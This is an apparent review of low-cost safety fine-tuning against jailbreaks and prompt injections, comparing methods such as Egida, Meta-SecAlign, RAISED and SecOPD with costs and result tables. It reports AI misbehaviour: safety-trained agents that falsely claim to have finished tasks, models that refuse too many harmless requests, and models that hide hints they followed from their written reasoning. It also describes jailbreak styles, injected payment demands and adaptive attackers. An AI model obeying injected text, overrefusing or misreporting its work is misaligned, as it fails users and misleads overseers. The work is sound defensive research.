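Most of the computation in adversarial training is spent finding attacks against the current model. A team can skip that search by writing the attacks in advance, with templates and paraphrases, and fine-tuning on them like any other training data. This is simpler, and the team can read, check and reuse the attacks. However, the attacks don't change as the model does, so the method is only worth using if the model also learns to resist attacks the team didn't prepare.

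### Building the training data

Egida, a dataset from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, is a well-documented example. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, removed near-duplicates and labelled each request by hand with one or more of 27 topics. They then made 20 scripted attack variants of each request. Eighteen use templates from earlier work on jailbreaks, which wrap the request in an invented scene, a piece of code or a list of rules for the answer. For the other two, a language model reworded the request, once in the past tense and once as a technical report. Including the original, each request has 21 versions, which would give 61,929 prompts. The dataset holds 61,830 because the language model sometimes refused to reword a request, and the team removed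 those cases.

The team then runs the model it wants to protect on the training part of the dataset, and a judge model (Meta's Llama Guard 3) labels the answers. The team keeps only the prompts that drew an unsafe answer, so each model's training set consists of prompts it failed on. For the four models in the study, these sets contained between 2,153 and 6,410 examples.

Each unsafe answer then needs a safe one to go with it. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues took these from two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Small, which saw the plain request and an instruction to answer as harmlessly as possible. They preferred Mistral's answers, because Phi-3 mostly produced one-line refusals. A single row of the data looks like this:

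| Part of the row | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | A question about how to get into someone else's email account | A public dataset |
| Disguised prompt | The same question, reworded as a request for a technical report | Scripted rewording |
| Rejected answer | A report with usable steps | The target model |
| Chosen answer | A refusal that explains why this would be harmful | Mistral 7B, answering the plain request |

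The last three parts go into DPO. If x̂ is the disguised prompt, r the chosen answer, u the rejected one and P₀ the probability under the frozen copy, the loss is

−log σ(βg), where g = log[P(r | x̂) / P₀(r | x̂)] − log[P(u | x̂) / P₀(u | x̂)].

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to g. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so g is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal 50 times as probable as before and the unsafe report one-fiftieth as probable, g is 7.8, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.38. The chosen answer was written for the plain request, so lowering the loss trains the model to respond to the disguised request as it would to the plain one.

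### What a few thousand pairs achieved

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained on 11 attack styles and six broad topics, such as cybercrime and hate, and tested on the remaining nine styles and three topics (weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health). They made the test harder by holding out the two styles that had drawn the most unsafe answers from the original models.

Training on all available pairs cut the attack success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, although Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving steadily with more data.

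The largest training runs cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. The $20 is the price of about ten hours on one H100 accelerator, but the training needed so much memory that the team spread it over 64 accelerators for roughly ten minutes. A team limited to eight would have to use LoRA or another way of saving memory, and the result might differ. The project's 270 training runs took 45 hours in total, while its 1,048 safety evaluations took 1,029 hours.

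The amount of data mattered more than its variety. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of training styles from one to 12 and the number of topics from one to six, more variety sometimes helped, but not significantly. A small team can therefore start with a handful of templates before considering larger collections, such as the tactics that the WildTeaming project mined from real conversations.

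Before training, the larger models were safer, but afterwards safety depended more on model family than on size. Llama 3.1 8B became safer than Qwen 2.5 72B after training on only 1,000 pairs. The most effective attack styles also differed between models, even within a family, so a team can't identify its model's weak points from results on other models.

The same readiness to learn seems to make Llama models refuse too much. On OR-Bench, the refusal rates of three of the four models stayed fairly stable, but Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts after nearly 4,000 pairs. Its score on an open-ended version of MMLU also dropped sharply, while its multiple-choice scores hardly changed. In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of OR-Bench's ordinary prompts and 70% of its hardest ones after 50,000 examples, while Qwen 2.5 72B remained stable even after 100,000.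 It is sensible to pause training about every thousand pairs to measure over-refusal, because the gains shrink after 2,000 pairs and the damage can appear suddenly.

It is less clear whether to add harmless examples to the training data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against it, since every mixture they tried with general preference data left the model easier to attack. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead recommends adding one harmless prompt for every harmful one to counter over-refusal. But the two recommendations concern different data. General preference data consists of everyday requests, whereas the second paper's harmless prompts are worded like jailbreaks, so they teach the model to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones that look similar. A team whose model starts to refuse too much should probably try these jailbreak-like prompts first.

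### Training on paraphrases alone

*MIXAT* includes a much less encouraging test of scripted attacks. Its baseline, PAP-AT, trains on the same persuasive paraphrases as MixAT, with the same losses and number of updates, but without the continuous attack. The table gives the results before and after training, with 40 harmful requests per attack.

| Model | ASR, trained paraphrases | ASR, human-written jailbreaks | ASR, optimised suffixes (GCG) | At-least-one ASR | XSTest compliance |
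|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 87.5% → 2.5% | 100% → 57.5% | 85% → 55% | 100% → 77.5% | 98.8% → 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 5% | 100% → 35% | 57.5% → 55% | 100% → 67.5% | 94.4% → 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5% → 10% | 100% → 2.5% | 70% → 67.5% | 100% → 85% | 99.2% → 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60% → 35% | 100% → 100% | 70% → 80% | 100% → 100% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

Fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on paraphrased attacks nearly eliminated the success of such attacks, but more than half of the optimised suffixes and human-written jailbreaks still worked. On Qwen2.5-32B, a third of the paraphrased attacks still succeeded after the training.

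PAP-AT also saves little money. A run on Zephyr-7B cost $8.9, compared with about $11 for MixAT, and a run on Qwen2.5-32B cost $30.4, compared with $52.7. By the count of operations given earlier, removing a ten-round attack search should cut the work per step to a sixth. The actual saving is much smaller, perhaps because both methods also spend time on ordinary conversations and on loading and moving data.

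The main advantage is that the model still answers most safe questions. Zephyr-7B answered 94% of those in XSTest, compared with 74% after MixAT. However, the quality of its answers fell. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades replies in a conversation, its score dropped from 61.4 to 54.1, and Qwen2.5-32B's dropped from 85.4 to 71.6. MixAT caused similar losses, so the paraphrases are probably not the cause. The ordinary conversations in the training data are a more likely cause, because they come from a public dataset and not from the model itself.

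### How far the lesson carries

Egida's results suggest that a model can learn something general from scripted attacks. Every style and topic in the test was absent from the model's training data, and training on one style worked nearly as well as training on 12, which would be surprising if the model had only memorised templates. PAP-AT's results suggest that this kind of training protects only against attacks similar to those in the training data. The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies used Llama-3.1-8B.

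The test attacks explain more of it. Egida's were all templates that existed before training began, so they couldn't exploit the trained model's remaining weaknesses. *MIXAT* used GCG, which optimises a suffix against the trained model over 500 steps, and two attacks in which another model keeps revising the prompt in response to the answers. When one of these revising attacks produced its prompts against the original Zephyr-7B, they worked on the PAP-AT version 5% of the time, compared with 32.5% when it produced them against the PAP-AT version itself. Egida's figures therefore probably underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

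The studies also summarise their results differently. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report an average over attack styles, while *MIXAT* emphasises at-least-one ASR. If we average *MIXAT*'s seven tests on Zephyr-7B as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues do, PAP-AT cuts ASR from 90% to 22%, but the at-least-one ASR for the same model is 77.5%.

The two studies' tests overlap only on human-written jailbreaks, which both drew partly from the same published collection. Egida's training templates included invented scenes and special rules like those in these jailbreaks, whereas PAP-AT's paraphrases only make the request sound more reasonable. Egida's better transfer may simply reflect that resemblance. PAP-AT's effect on these jailbreaks was also inconsistent across models. Their success rate fell to 2.5% on Qwen2.5-14B but stayed at 100% on the 32B version.

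Scripted training seems to protect against more than its own templates, but mostly against other fixed rewordings. It did almost nothing against optimised suffixes on three of the four models in the table. It may be worth $3 for a service whose users mostly copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it would be a mistake to rely on it against someone willing to work on an attack for an afternoon.

### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

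*MIXAT* also measured how much fresh attacks matter by training a version of MixAT on attacks that were all generated on the original model and never updated. At-least-one ASR rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (The paper's detailed results give 15% instead of 12.5%, and 55% instead of 52.5%.) Llama-3-8B also answered 12.5% of undisguised harmful requests, up from none.

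A model learns almost nothing more from an attack it has already learned to refuse, however often the attack is repeated. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability p, training on that example pushes up the word's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.95 when p is 5% and 0.01 when p is 99%. Each update also shifts the model's weaknesses, and a fixed set contains no examples of the new ones, which a fresh search would find.

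A set can even be out of date before training starts if its attacks were developed on another model. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used a published pool with one role-play jailbreak for each of 200 HarmBench requests. Some of these jailbreaks didn't work on the undefended target models, so the team generated replacements until it had a working attack for more than 90% of the training requests. Egida's procedure avoids this problem by keeping only the prompts that work on the target. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* goes further by having the model answer each prompt several times and selecting the prompts that most often lead to harmful answers.

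Prepared attacks still have some value. When MixAT used them, its at-least-one ASR on Zephyr-7B was 25%, compared with 77.5% for PAP-AT. They also made Llama-3-8B less prone to over-refusal, raising its XSTest compliance from 40% to 56%. A low-compute compromise would be to train the model on its current failures, run all the templates against the new version, and repeat with the attacks that still work. This updates the selection of attacks, but it can't produce a kind of attack that the templates don't contain.

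### Consistency training

Both the attacks and the answers in a training set can become outdated. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe two ways this happens to the answers. If a developer changes its rules about what the model should refuse, training on old answers will teach the model the old rules. If the answers came from a weaker model, training on them can make a stronger model worse.

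Their solution is to train the model on its own answers. Most chat models already refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly, so a team can record that refusal and train the model to give the same response when the request is disguised. Nobody has to write refusals or choose another model to supply them.

Irpan and colleagues compare two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had developed earlier to stop models from giving in to a user's opinions, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The disguised prompt is the input, and the model's answer to the plain prompt is the target. Activation consistency training (ACT) uses no answers at all. It trains the hidden states for the disguised prompt to match those for the plain one, by minimising the average of

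‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

over all layers and a selection of tokens, where h₀ comes from the original model. Matching every token made training unstable, so they used only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. If the disguise comes before the request, this includes the request itself. If some of it comes after, there may be little left to match except the markers that end the user's turn.

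For the training data, they disguised HarmBench requests in several ways and kept the cases where the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then tested the models on harmful prompts from ClearHarm and WildguardTest, using both jailbreaks from training and new ones. To measure over-refusal, they used 86 questions from XSTest and 105 harmless questions from WildJailbreak that are worded like jailbreaks. The table shows results for the largest open model and the commercial model they tested, both from Google.

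| Model | Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildguardTest | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Older model's answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
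| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

DPO used the model's response to the plain prompt as the preferred answer and its response to the disguised prompt as the rejected one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO stopped about as many jailbreaks as BCT, and the model answered more XSTest questions but fewer WildJailbreak ones.

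BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT on both models, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the WildJailbreak questions. Irpan and colleagues note that some milder settings gave less protection but preserved more helpfulness. They did not add harmless examples to the training data, but expect that doing so would reduce over-refusal. ACT had much smaller side effects, and none that these tests detected on Gemma 3 27B. Combining the methods on Gemini worked about as well as BCT alone.

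The evidence that fresh answers are better is mixed. On Gemma 3 27B, answers from the previous generation of the model led to more over-refusal than BCT, but on Gemini they led to less. MMLU scores were slightly lower with the older answers on all three models tested. For refusals, borrowing answers from another model, as Egida does, may therefore do little harm.

Consistency training can only extend good behaviour that a model already has. The undefended Zephyr-7B answered 85% of *MIXAT*'s harmful requests when they were undisguised, so it would supply few refusals to copy. Without the filter that Irpan and colleagues used, the method could even make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models deliberately trained to have various faults. The methods generally suppressed some faults, such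 as cheating on the measure of success, but amplified the tendency to flatter users.

Later work also casts doubt on how reliably BCT stops jailbreaks. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks, and its ASR on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51%. Irpan and colleagues had reduced the same model's ASR from 76% to 11%. The different starting points show that the two teams' tests differed, but a small team can't count on getting the better result. Averaged over five models, Gautam and colleagues got their largest gains against jailbreaks by matching the model's attention patterns (which earlier tokens it draws on at each point), with ACT close behind. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a team that rents a model and can only submit training examples is limited to BCT.

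This training may also make manipulation harder to spot for teams that read a model's written reasoning. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, used BCT to stop two models from following hints about the answer to a multiple-choice question. When the trained models still followed a hint, they mentioned it less often than before. The experiment didn't cover jailbreaks, but the cause would apply there too, because the target answer comes from a prompt without the disguise and so never mentions it.

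Gautam and colleagues found that consistency training for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's defences. They trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, and its ASR on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They attribute the rise to the model having learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

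## Fine-tuning on automatically generated prompt injections

Developers want a model to refuse a jailbreak because the request itself is harmful, but an agent that encounters a prompt injection is usually working on a legitimate request, and refusing to continue would fail the user. The best response is the one the agent would have given without the injection. Training data for agents therefore needs to include examples of the model completing ordinary tasks despite the injected text.

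The model also has to keep following the legitimate instructions in tool results. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file of landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment to match. An attacker could put a demand for a payment to another account in the same file. If every instruction in the training data's tool results is hostile, the model may learn to ignore the landlord's notices along with the attacker's demand.

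### Templated injections

Two early methods, StruQ (2024) and SecAlign (2025), build their training data from templates. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes both before proposing changes. Chat models receive their input in labelled parts, such as the system prompt and the user's message, and StruQ adds a part for untrusted data from outside sources. The software that assembles the input keeps text from escaping its part, but the model still has to learn what the new label means. StruQ teaches this by supervised fine-tuning on examples where the data contains an injected instruction and the target answer does not follow it.

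SecAlign makes each injection by combining two examples from a public collection of instructions. For instance, one instruction might be to give a recipe for a named dish, with "omelette" as the data, and the other might be a question about the origins of yoga. SecAlign adds the yoga question after "omelette", and DPO trains the model to favour the recipe over an answer about yoga. This requires no search for attacks, so the data takes very little effort to produce.

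When Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to zero. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 59.8% to 6.2%.

### Random positions and the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues traced part of this damage to the position of the injections. SecAlign always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request follows several instructions in the system prompt. The trained model treated the request as the injection and returned an empty answer when asked to adjust the rent.

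Meta-SecAlign puts the injection at the end of the data in 45% of examples and at the beginning in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, the injection imitates a finished exchange followed by a new instruction, which only makes sense at the end of the data.

SecAlign used answers from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. Meta-SecAlign instead uses answers that the original model generates before fine-tuning. The model's answer to the clean task is the preferred one, and its answer to the injected question alone is the rejected one. Because the model gets the two separately, it doesn't need to resist injections to produce good training data.

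The table shows both changes on Llama-3.3-70B. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and SEP is a set of about 9,100 instructions, each with its own injection.

| Source of answers | Position | GPQA Diamond | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo ASR | InjecAgent ASR | SEP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 50.0% | 59.8% | 14.7% | 53.8% | 99.7% |
| Model itself | Fixed | 38.9% | 15.5% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
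| Model itself | Random | 48.0% | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Random | 50.5% | 15.5% | 0% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | Random | 49.5% | 57.7% | 7.7% | 28.5% | 36.2% |

Both settings with an AgentDojo ASR of zero also left the agent nearly useless. Among the trained versions, the one trained on answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model than Llama, had the weakest protection. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between those answers and Llama's own style. The evidence that training on another model's answers does harm is much clearer for injections than for jailbreak refusals, where it was mixed, perhaps because the training target is a full answer instead of a short refusal.

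The rise in AgentDojo utility from 59.8% to 84.5% is not typical, because the original Llama model often produced no usable tool call or repeated the same calls, and training happened to fix this. On Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, utility fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%. Chen and colleagues repeated the user's request after every tool result in all their AgentDojo tests, with and without the training, so the figures in the table include the effect of that repetition.

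Training on single questions with no tools still protected agents that use tools. The protection also extended to injections in the middle of a document, although the training data had none there. On 11,000 news articles with several injections woven into the text, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 52.9% to zero. The trained model was also better at handling instructions as text. When asked to reword a command without carrying it out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

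Meta-SecAlign is also cheap to train. Training on 19,157 pairs took less than half an hour on eight H100s for an 8-billion-parameter model, and seven hours on eight H200s for the 70-billion-parameter model. At about $2 an hour for an H100 and $5 for an H200, the runs cost roughly $8 and $280. As with MixAT, a team can weaken or strengthen the LoRA change without retraining.

### Tasks left unfinished

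Even with these changes, a trained agent may fail to take a necessary step. Dhouib and colleagues describe a task in which a user asks for a password change and the service emails a verification code. The original model reads the code and finishes the change, but the trained model stops at the code and asks the user for it, despite an instruction to complete the task without further help. In other cases, the trained model claimed to have finished when it had not. A false report, such as saying that an invitation was sent when it was not, is probably worse than stopping to ask.

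They attribute this to an imbalance in the training data. Every example trains the model not to follow hostile directions in tool results, but few require it to follow helpful ones. The model can therefore score well by using tool results as information and never letting them determine its next action.

Dhouib and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma-4-12B, one of Google's open models, seven tasks without injections, four from benchmarks and three they designed. The original model completed all seven. After supervised fine-tuning it completed none, and after training with SecAlign++, their name for the Meta-SecAlign recipe, it completed three. On four tasks they designed, Nvidia's open model Nemotron completed none after supervised fine-tuning and two after SecAlign++.

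These tasks illustrate the failure but are too few to show how common it is. Benchmark results suggest that it matters. On AgentDyn, which deliberately includes helpful outside instructions, SecAlign++ reduced Gemma's utility from 61.7% to 45.6%, or by about ten of the 60 tasks. A team could test its own agent by writing a dozen tasks that require a confirmation code, a corrected file name or a second attempt, and running them before and after training.

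### How RAISED builds its data

Dhouib and colleagues propose RAISED, in which a frozen copy of the model writes training tasks containing the missing kind of guidance. The copy does all the writing, in separate calls that share no memory.

The frozen copy first generates a small working environment, which includes records, three to six tools written as short Python programs, a user's request, and a program that checks whether the request was fulfilled. Most requests need three to eight tool calls, with later calls depending on earlier results.

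The prompts steer the model towards tasks where a tool result must change what the agent does next. A tool may reveal a step that the user didn't mention, an error message may name the correct record, or an action that looks complete may come back as "pending". In some tasks, the legitimate guidance is worded like an injection, so the agent can't tell the two apart by tone.

Another call to the frozen copy then attempts the task, using the tools normally. RAISED keeps the attempt only if it succeeds. For tasks that change the records, the checking program must report failure before the attempt and success after it, which removes tasks that were already complete. For tasks that only ask for information, the check applies to the final answer.

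The frozen copy next writes an injection for one or more of the tool results in the successful attempt. It can see the tool result and the available tools, but not the user's request or the full solution. It chooses the injection's wording and position. If the attack needs an extra tool, RAISED adds that tool to both the clean and the injected version, so that the tool's presence doesn't reveal which version contains the injection.

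This continues until there are 10,000 successful attempts for each model. The last step is to train a second copy, the student, to behave in the injected version as the frozen copy did in the clean one.

### Matching the clean predictions

For each token in a successful attempt, the frozen copy's predictions form a probability distribution qᵢ over possible next tokens. The student reads either the clean history hᵢ or the same history with injections, h̃ᵢ, and is trained to minimise

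L(θ) = E[ Σᵢ KL( qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ) ) ], with h′ᵢ either hᵢ or h̃ᵢ.

E averages over the attempts, and p_θ is the student's distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log[ q(v) / p(v) ],

where v runs over the possible tokens. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

In the dentist example, suppose that after reading the clean reviews, the frozen copy gives a 90% probability to starting its answer and 10% to making another tool call. After reading the injected reviews, the student gives 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.7) = 0.79. It falls to zero if the student returns to 90% and 10%. If training pushed the student to 99% and 1%, the divergence would rise to 0.14. The loss therefore discourages the student from becoming more reluctant to use tools than the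 original model was.

Half the training examples contain injections and half are clean. The clean ones keep the student close to the original on ordinary work.

Dhouib and colleagues store the probabilities of the 256 most likely tokens at each position and combine the rest into a single value. For 10,000 attempts, this takes about 15 gigabytes per model. Computing the probabilities took well under an hour with eight parallel workers on a cluster of Nvidia GB200 accelerators. Each run of the SecAlign++ baseline used one GB200. The appendix doesn't report the time or hardware used to train the student, or the compute used to generate the tasks, so the total compute RAISED requires is unknown. Training the student takes only one pass through the 10,000 attempts with LoRA, but generation may take more compute because it involves writing, solving and discarding many tasks.

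### Which part of RAISED helps

In a controlled comparison, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma separately with three objectives, each time using the same 5,000 attempts, LoRA with a rank of 16 and 313 weight updates. On 500 ordinary questions that the original model had answered correctly, the average divergence from that model was 0.044 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.029 after DPO and 0.0010 after self-distillation. Self-distillation would be expected to produce the smallest divergence, because it minimises almost the same quantity during training. A small divergence also doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish its tasks.

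Another experiment on Gemma measured agent performance directly. It compared RAISED's tasks with Glaive, a public set of tool-use conversations into which the researchers inserted unrelated instructions.

| Training data | Objective | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
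| Glaive | DPO | 79.1% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Written by the model | DPO | 82.2% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| Written by the model | Self-distillation | 83.5% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

All the combinations stopped nearly all the attacks, so they differ mainly in utility. Starting from DPO on Glaive, changing either the objective or the data recovered about seven points on AgentDyn. A team that already has a working DPO pipeline could therefore get much of the benefit by changing only the data.

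The type of task matters more than whether the model wrote it. When Dhouib and colleagues stopped steering the model towards tasks that contain helpful guidance, utility on AgentDyn fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, close to the result for Glaive. Adding some hand-written tasks of this type to an existing collection might therefore be enough, though nobody in these studies tried that.

### Results on three models

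The main comparison covers Gemma-4-12B, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and Qwen3.8-27B. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Model | Training | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo utility under attack | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemma | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
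| Gemma | RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron | None | 48.5% | 39.9% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron | SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 47.7% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron | RAISED | 50.2% | 46.4% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen | None | 88.7% | 80.0% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen | SecAlign++ | 88.7% | 84.2% | 1.9% | 70.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen | RAISED | 87.3% | 84.1% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 0.1% |

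RAISED's advantage over SecAlign++ differs between models. On Gemma, both methods stopped almost all attacks, but RAISED preserved much more utility. On Nemotron, RAISED stopped more attacks. On Qwen, which was already hard to attack, SecAlign++ had slightly higher utility and RAISED had a slightly lower attack success rate, so a team might reasonably choose the simpler method.

The comparison isn't quite even, because RAISED trained on 10,000 attempts with tools, while SecAlign++ trained on 5,008 single questions without them. Doubling the SecAlign++ training on Nemotron reduced its AgentDojo ASR from 4.0% to 0.7%, close to RAISED's, but the model's score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Its AgentDyn utility stayed at 22.2%, so a team that tested only agent tasks and attacks could have missed the drop in its MBPP score.

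As with any self-distillation, the student also keeps the original model's mistakes. Dhouib and colleagues also tested prompting and filtering defences, which do not change the model's weights and have different problems.

### Attackers who adapt to the training

The main objection to these results is that every attack in them was static. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith (2026), which trains an attacker against each defended model, but in most configurations the attacker never succeeded during training and so had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness, and they limit their claims to static attacks.

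That caution is well founded, since PISmith reached an attack success rate of 100% within ten attempts against Meta-SecAlign's eight-billion-parameter model. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on Qwen3.6-27B, where PISmith succeeded within ten attempts on 97.9% of SEP examples against the original model and 94.0% after Meta-SecAlign training.

SecOPD resembles RAISED in that a frozen copy reading the clean input supplies the training signal. But RAISED trains on the frozen copy's stored answers, whereas SecOPD has the student answer the injected input itself and then scores every token of that answer:

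Aₜ = log P₀(zₜ | clean input) − log P(zₜ | injected input).

Here zₜ is the token that the student wrote, P₀ is the frozen copy's probability and P is the student's. Both probabilities also depend on the tokens written so far. If a token that starts the attacker's task has a probability of 50% under the student and 0.1% under the frozen copy, its score is −6.2 and training makes it less likely. A token scores zero if both models give it the same probability.

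Some answers complete both the user's task and the attacker's. DPO has to prefer or reject such an answer as a whole, but SecOPD can discourage just the part that completes the attacker's task.

After this training, PISmith succeeded on only 9.0% of the SEP examples. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the same model had an ASR of 4.7%, against 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign. Judged on AgentDojo alone, the two defences would seem about equally good, even though Meta-SecAlign was ten times easier for an adaptive attacker to break.

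The result is encouraging for training with a clean-input teacher, but it doesn't show that RAISED would work as well. SecOPD corrects the student's own mistakes during training, while RAISED trains the student only on successful attempts. Peng and colleagues used about 19,000 single-question examples and trained through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, so a team doesn't necessarily need its own accelerators to use this method.

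### Training on the model's own failures

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the student's mistakes, but adds a written explanation of each one. The researchers start with 402 user tasks, each with a correct solution, from a public collection of tool-use records. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 38 malicious instructions that the available tools could carry out. The researchers add 285 harmless but unrelated requests, so that the injected text isn't always obviously malicious. Each one gets an opening phrase from a pool of 750 templates, most of them from an earlier benchmark.

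The injections go into about 38% of the tool results. At each step, the model being trained proposes three actions, some of which follow the injection. In one example, the user wanted to save an article and check that it was there, and an injection contained an instruction to create a folder in a sensitive system directory. One proposed action was to create the folder, another was to ask the user whether to create it, and the third described it as a requirement still to be met.

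Claude then compares these proposals with the correct action. In a short piece of reasoning, it restates the user's goal, points out the injection, and explains why the correct action is better and what the unsafe ones might have caused. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write this reasoning and then take the correct action. The final dataset has 3,698 task records and 22,339 steps.

On AgentDojo, the training cut ASR from 7.6% to 1.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 17.0% to 1.1% on Qwen3-8B. Utility rose from 27.8% to 37.1% on Llama but fell from 60.8% to 51.5% on Qwen, a loss of about nine of the 97 tasks. Llama-3.1-8B is a weak agent even without the training, and on AgentDyn it completed about seven of 60 tasks before training and six afterwards. These numbers are too small to show whether the method avoids leaving tasks unfinished.

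The stronger evidence comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues used RL-Hammer to train separate attackers against each model, then ran the attackers on 100 InjecAgent cases. After 20 rounds of attacker training, the average attack success rate on Llama was 98.5% without a defence, 69.5% after Meta-SecAlign and 17.5% after Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning. On Qwen it fell from 59.5% to 17.0%.

The comparison with the model's own failed proposals seems essential. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the reasoning but kept the restated goal and the warning about the injection, the attacker succeeded 65.0% of the time on Qwen, slightly more often than against the undefended model. Asking the original Qwen model to reason in the same way, without any training, only reduced ASR on AgentDojo from 17.0% to 14.8%.

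The protection depends on the model writing out its reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the trained Qwen model's AgentDojo ASR rose from 1.1% to 14.3%. A team that disables reasoning to save time would lose most of the benefit. Training didn't make Qwen slower, since its average reasoning length fell from 452 to 370 tokens per response. But a model that normally answers without reasoning would have to write extra tokens at every step.

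Wang and colleagues don't report the hours or price of the training. The reasoning averages 396 tokens per step, for a total of about 8.8 million tokens of output from Claude. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost about $130, not counting the input, which includes the task's history at every step. Testing may cost more than training, because each learned attacker needs its own training run on five A100s, and the study trained two attackers for each model.

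### The large-laboratory version

The most expensive approach is to search for strong injections during training. *SecPO* does this by trying up to 240 candidate injections for a training example and keeping the strongest. Training a model with eight billion weights took 18 hours on 16 H200s, which would cost about $1,440 at $5 per GPU-hour. That is about 180 times the estimated cost of Meta-SecAlign on a model of the same size.

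After Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on the prompt injections found by the search, an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per AgentDojo task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign.

Part of this gain came from a cheap change to the DPO loss. Meta-SecAlign compares the model in training with a frozen copy that reads the same injected input, and the frozen copy often favours the attacker's answer. *SecPO* gives the frozen copy the clean input instead, as CAPO does:

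−log σ( β log[P(r | x̂) / P₀(r | x)] − β log[P(u | x̂) / P₀(u | x)] ),

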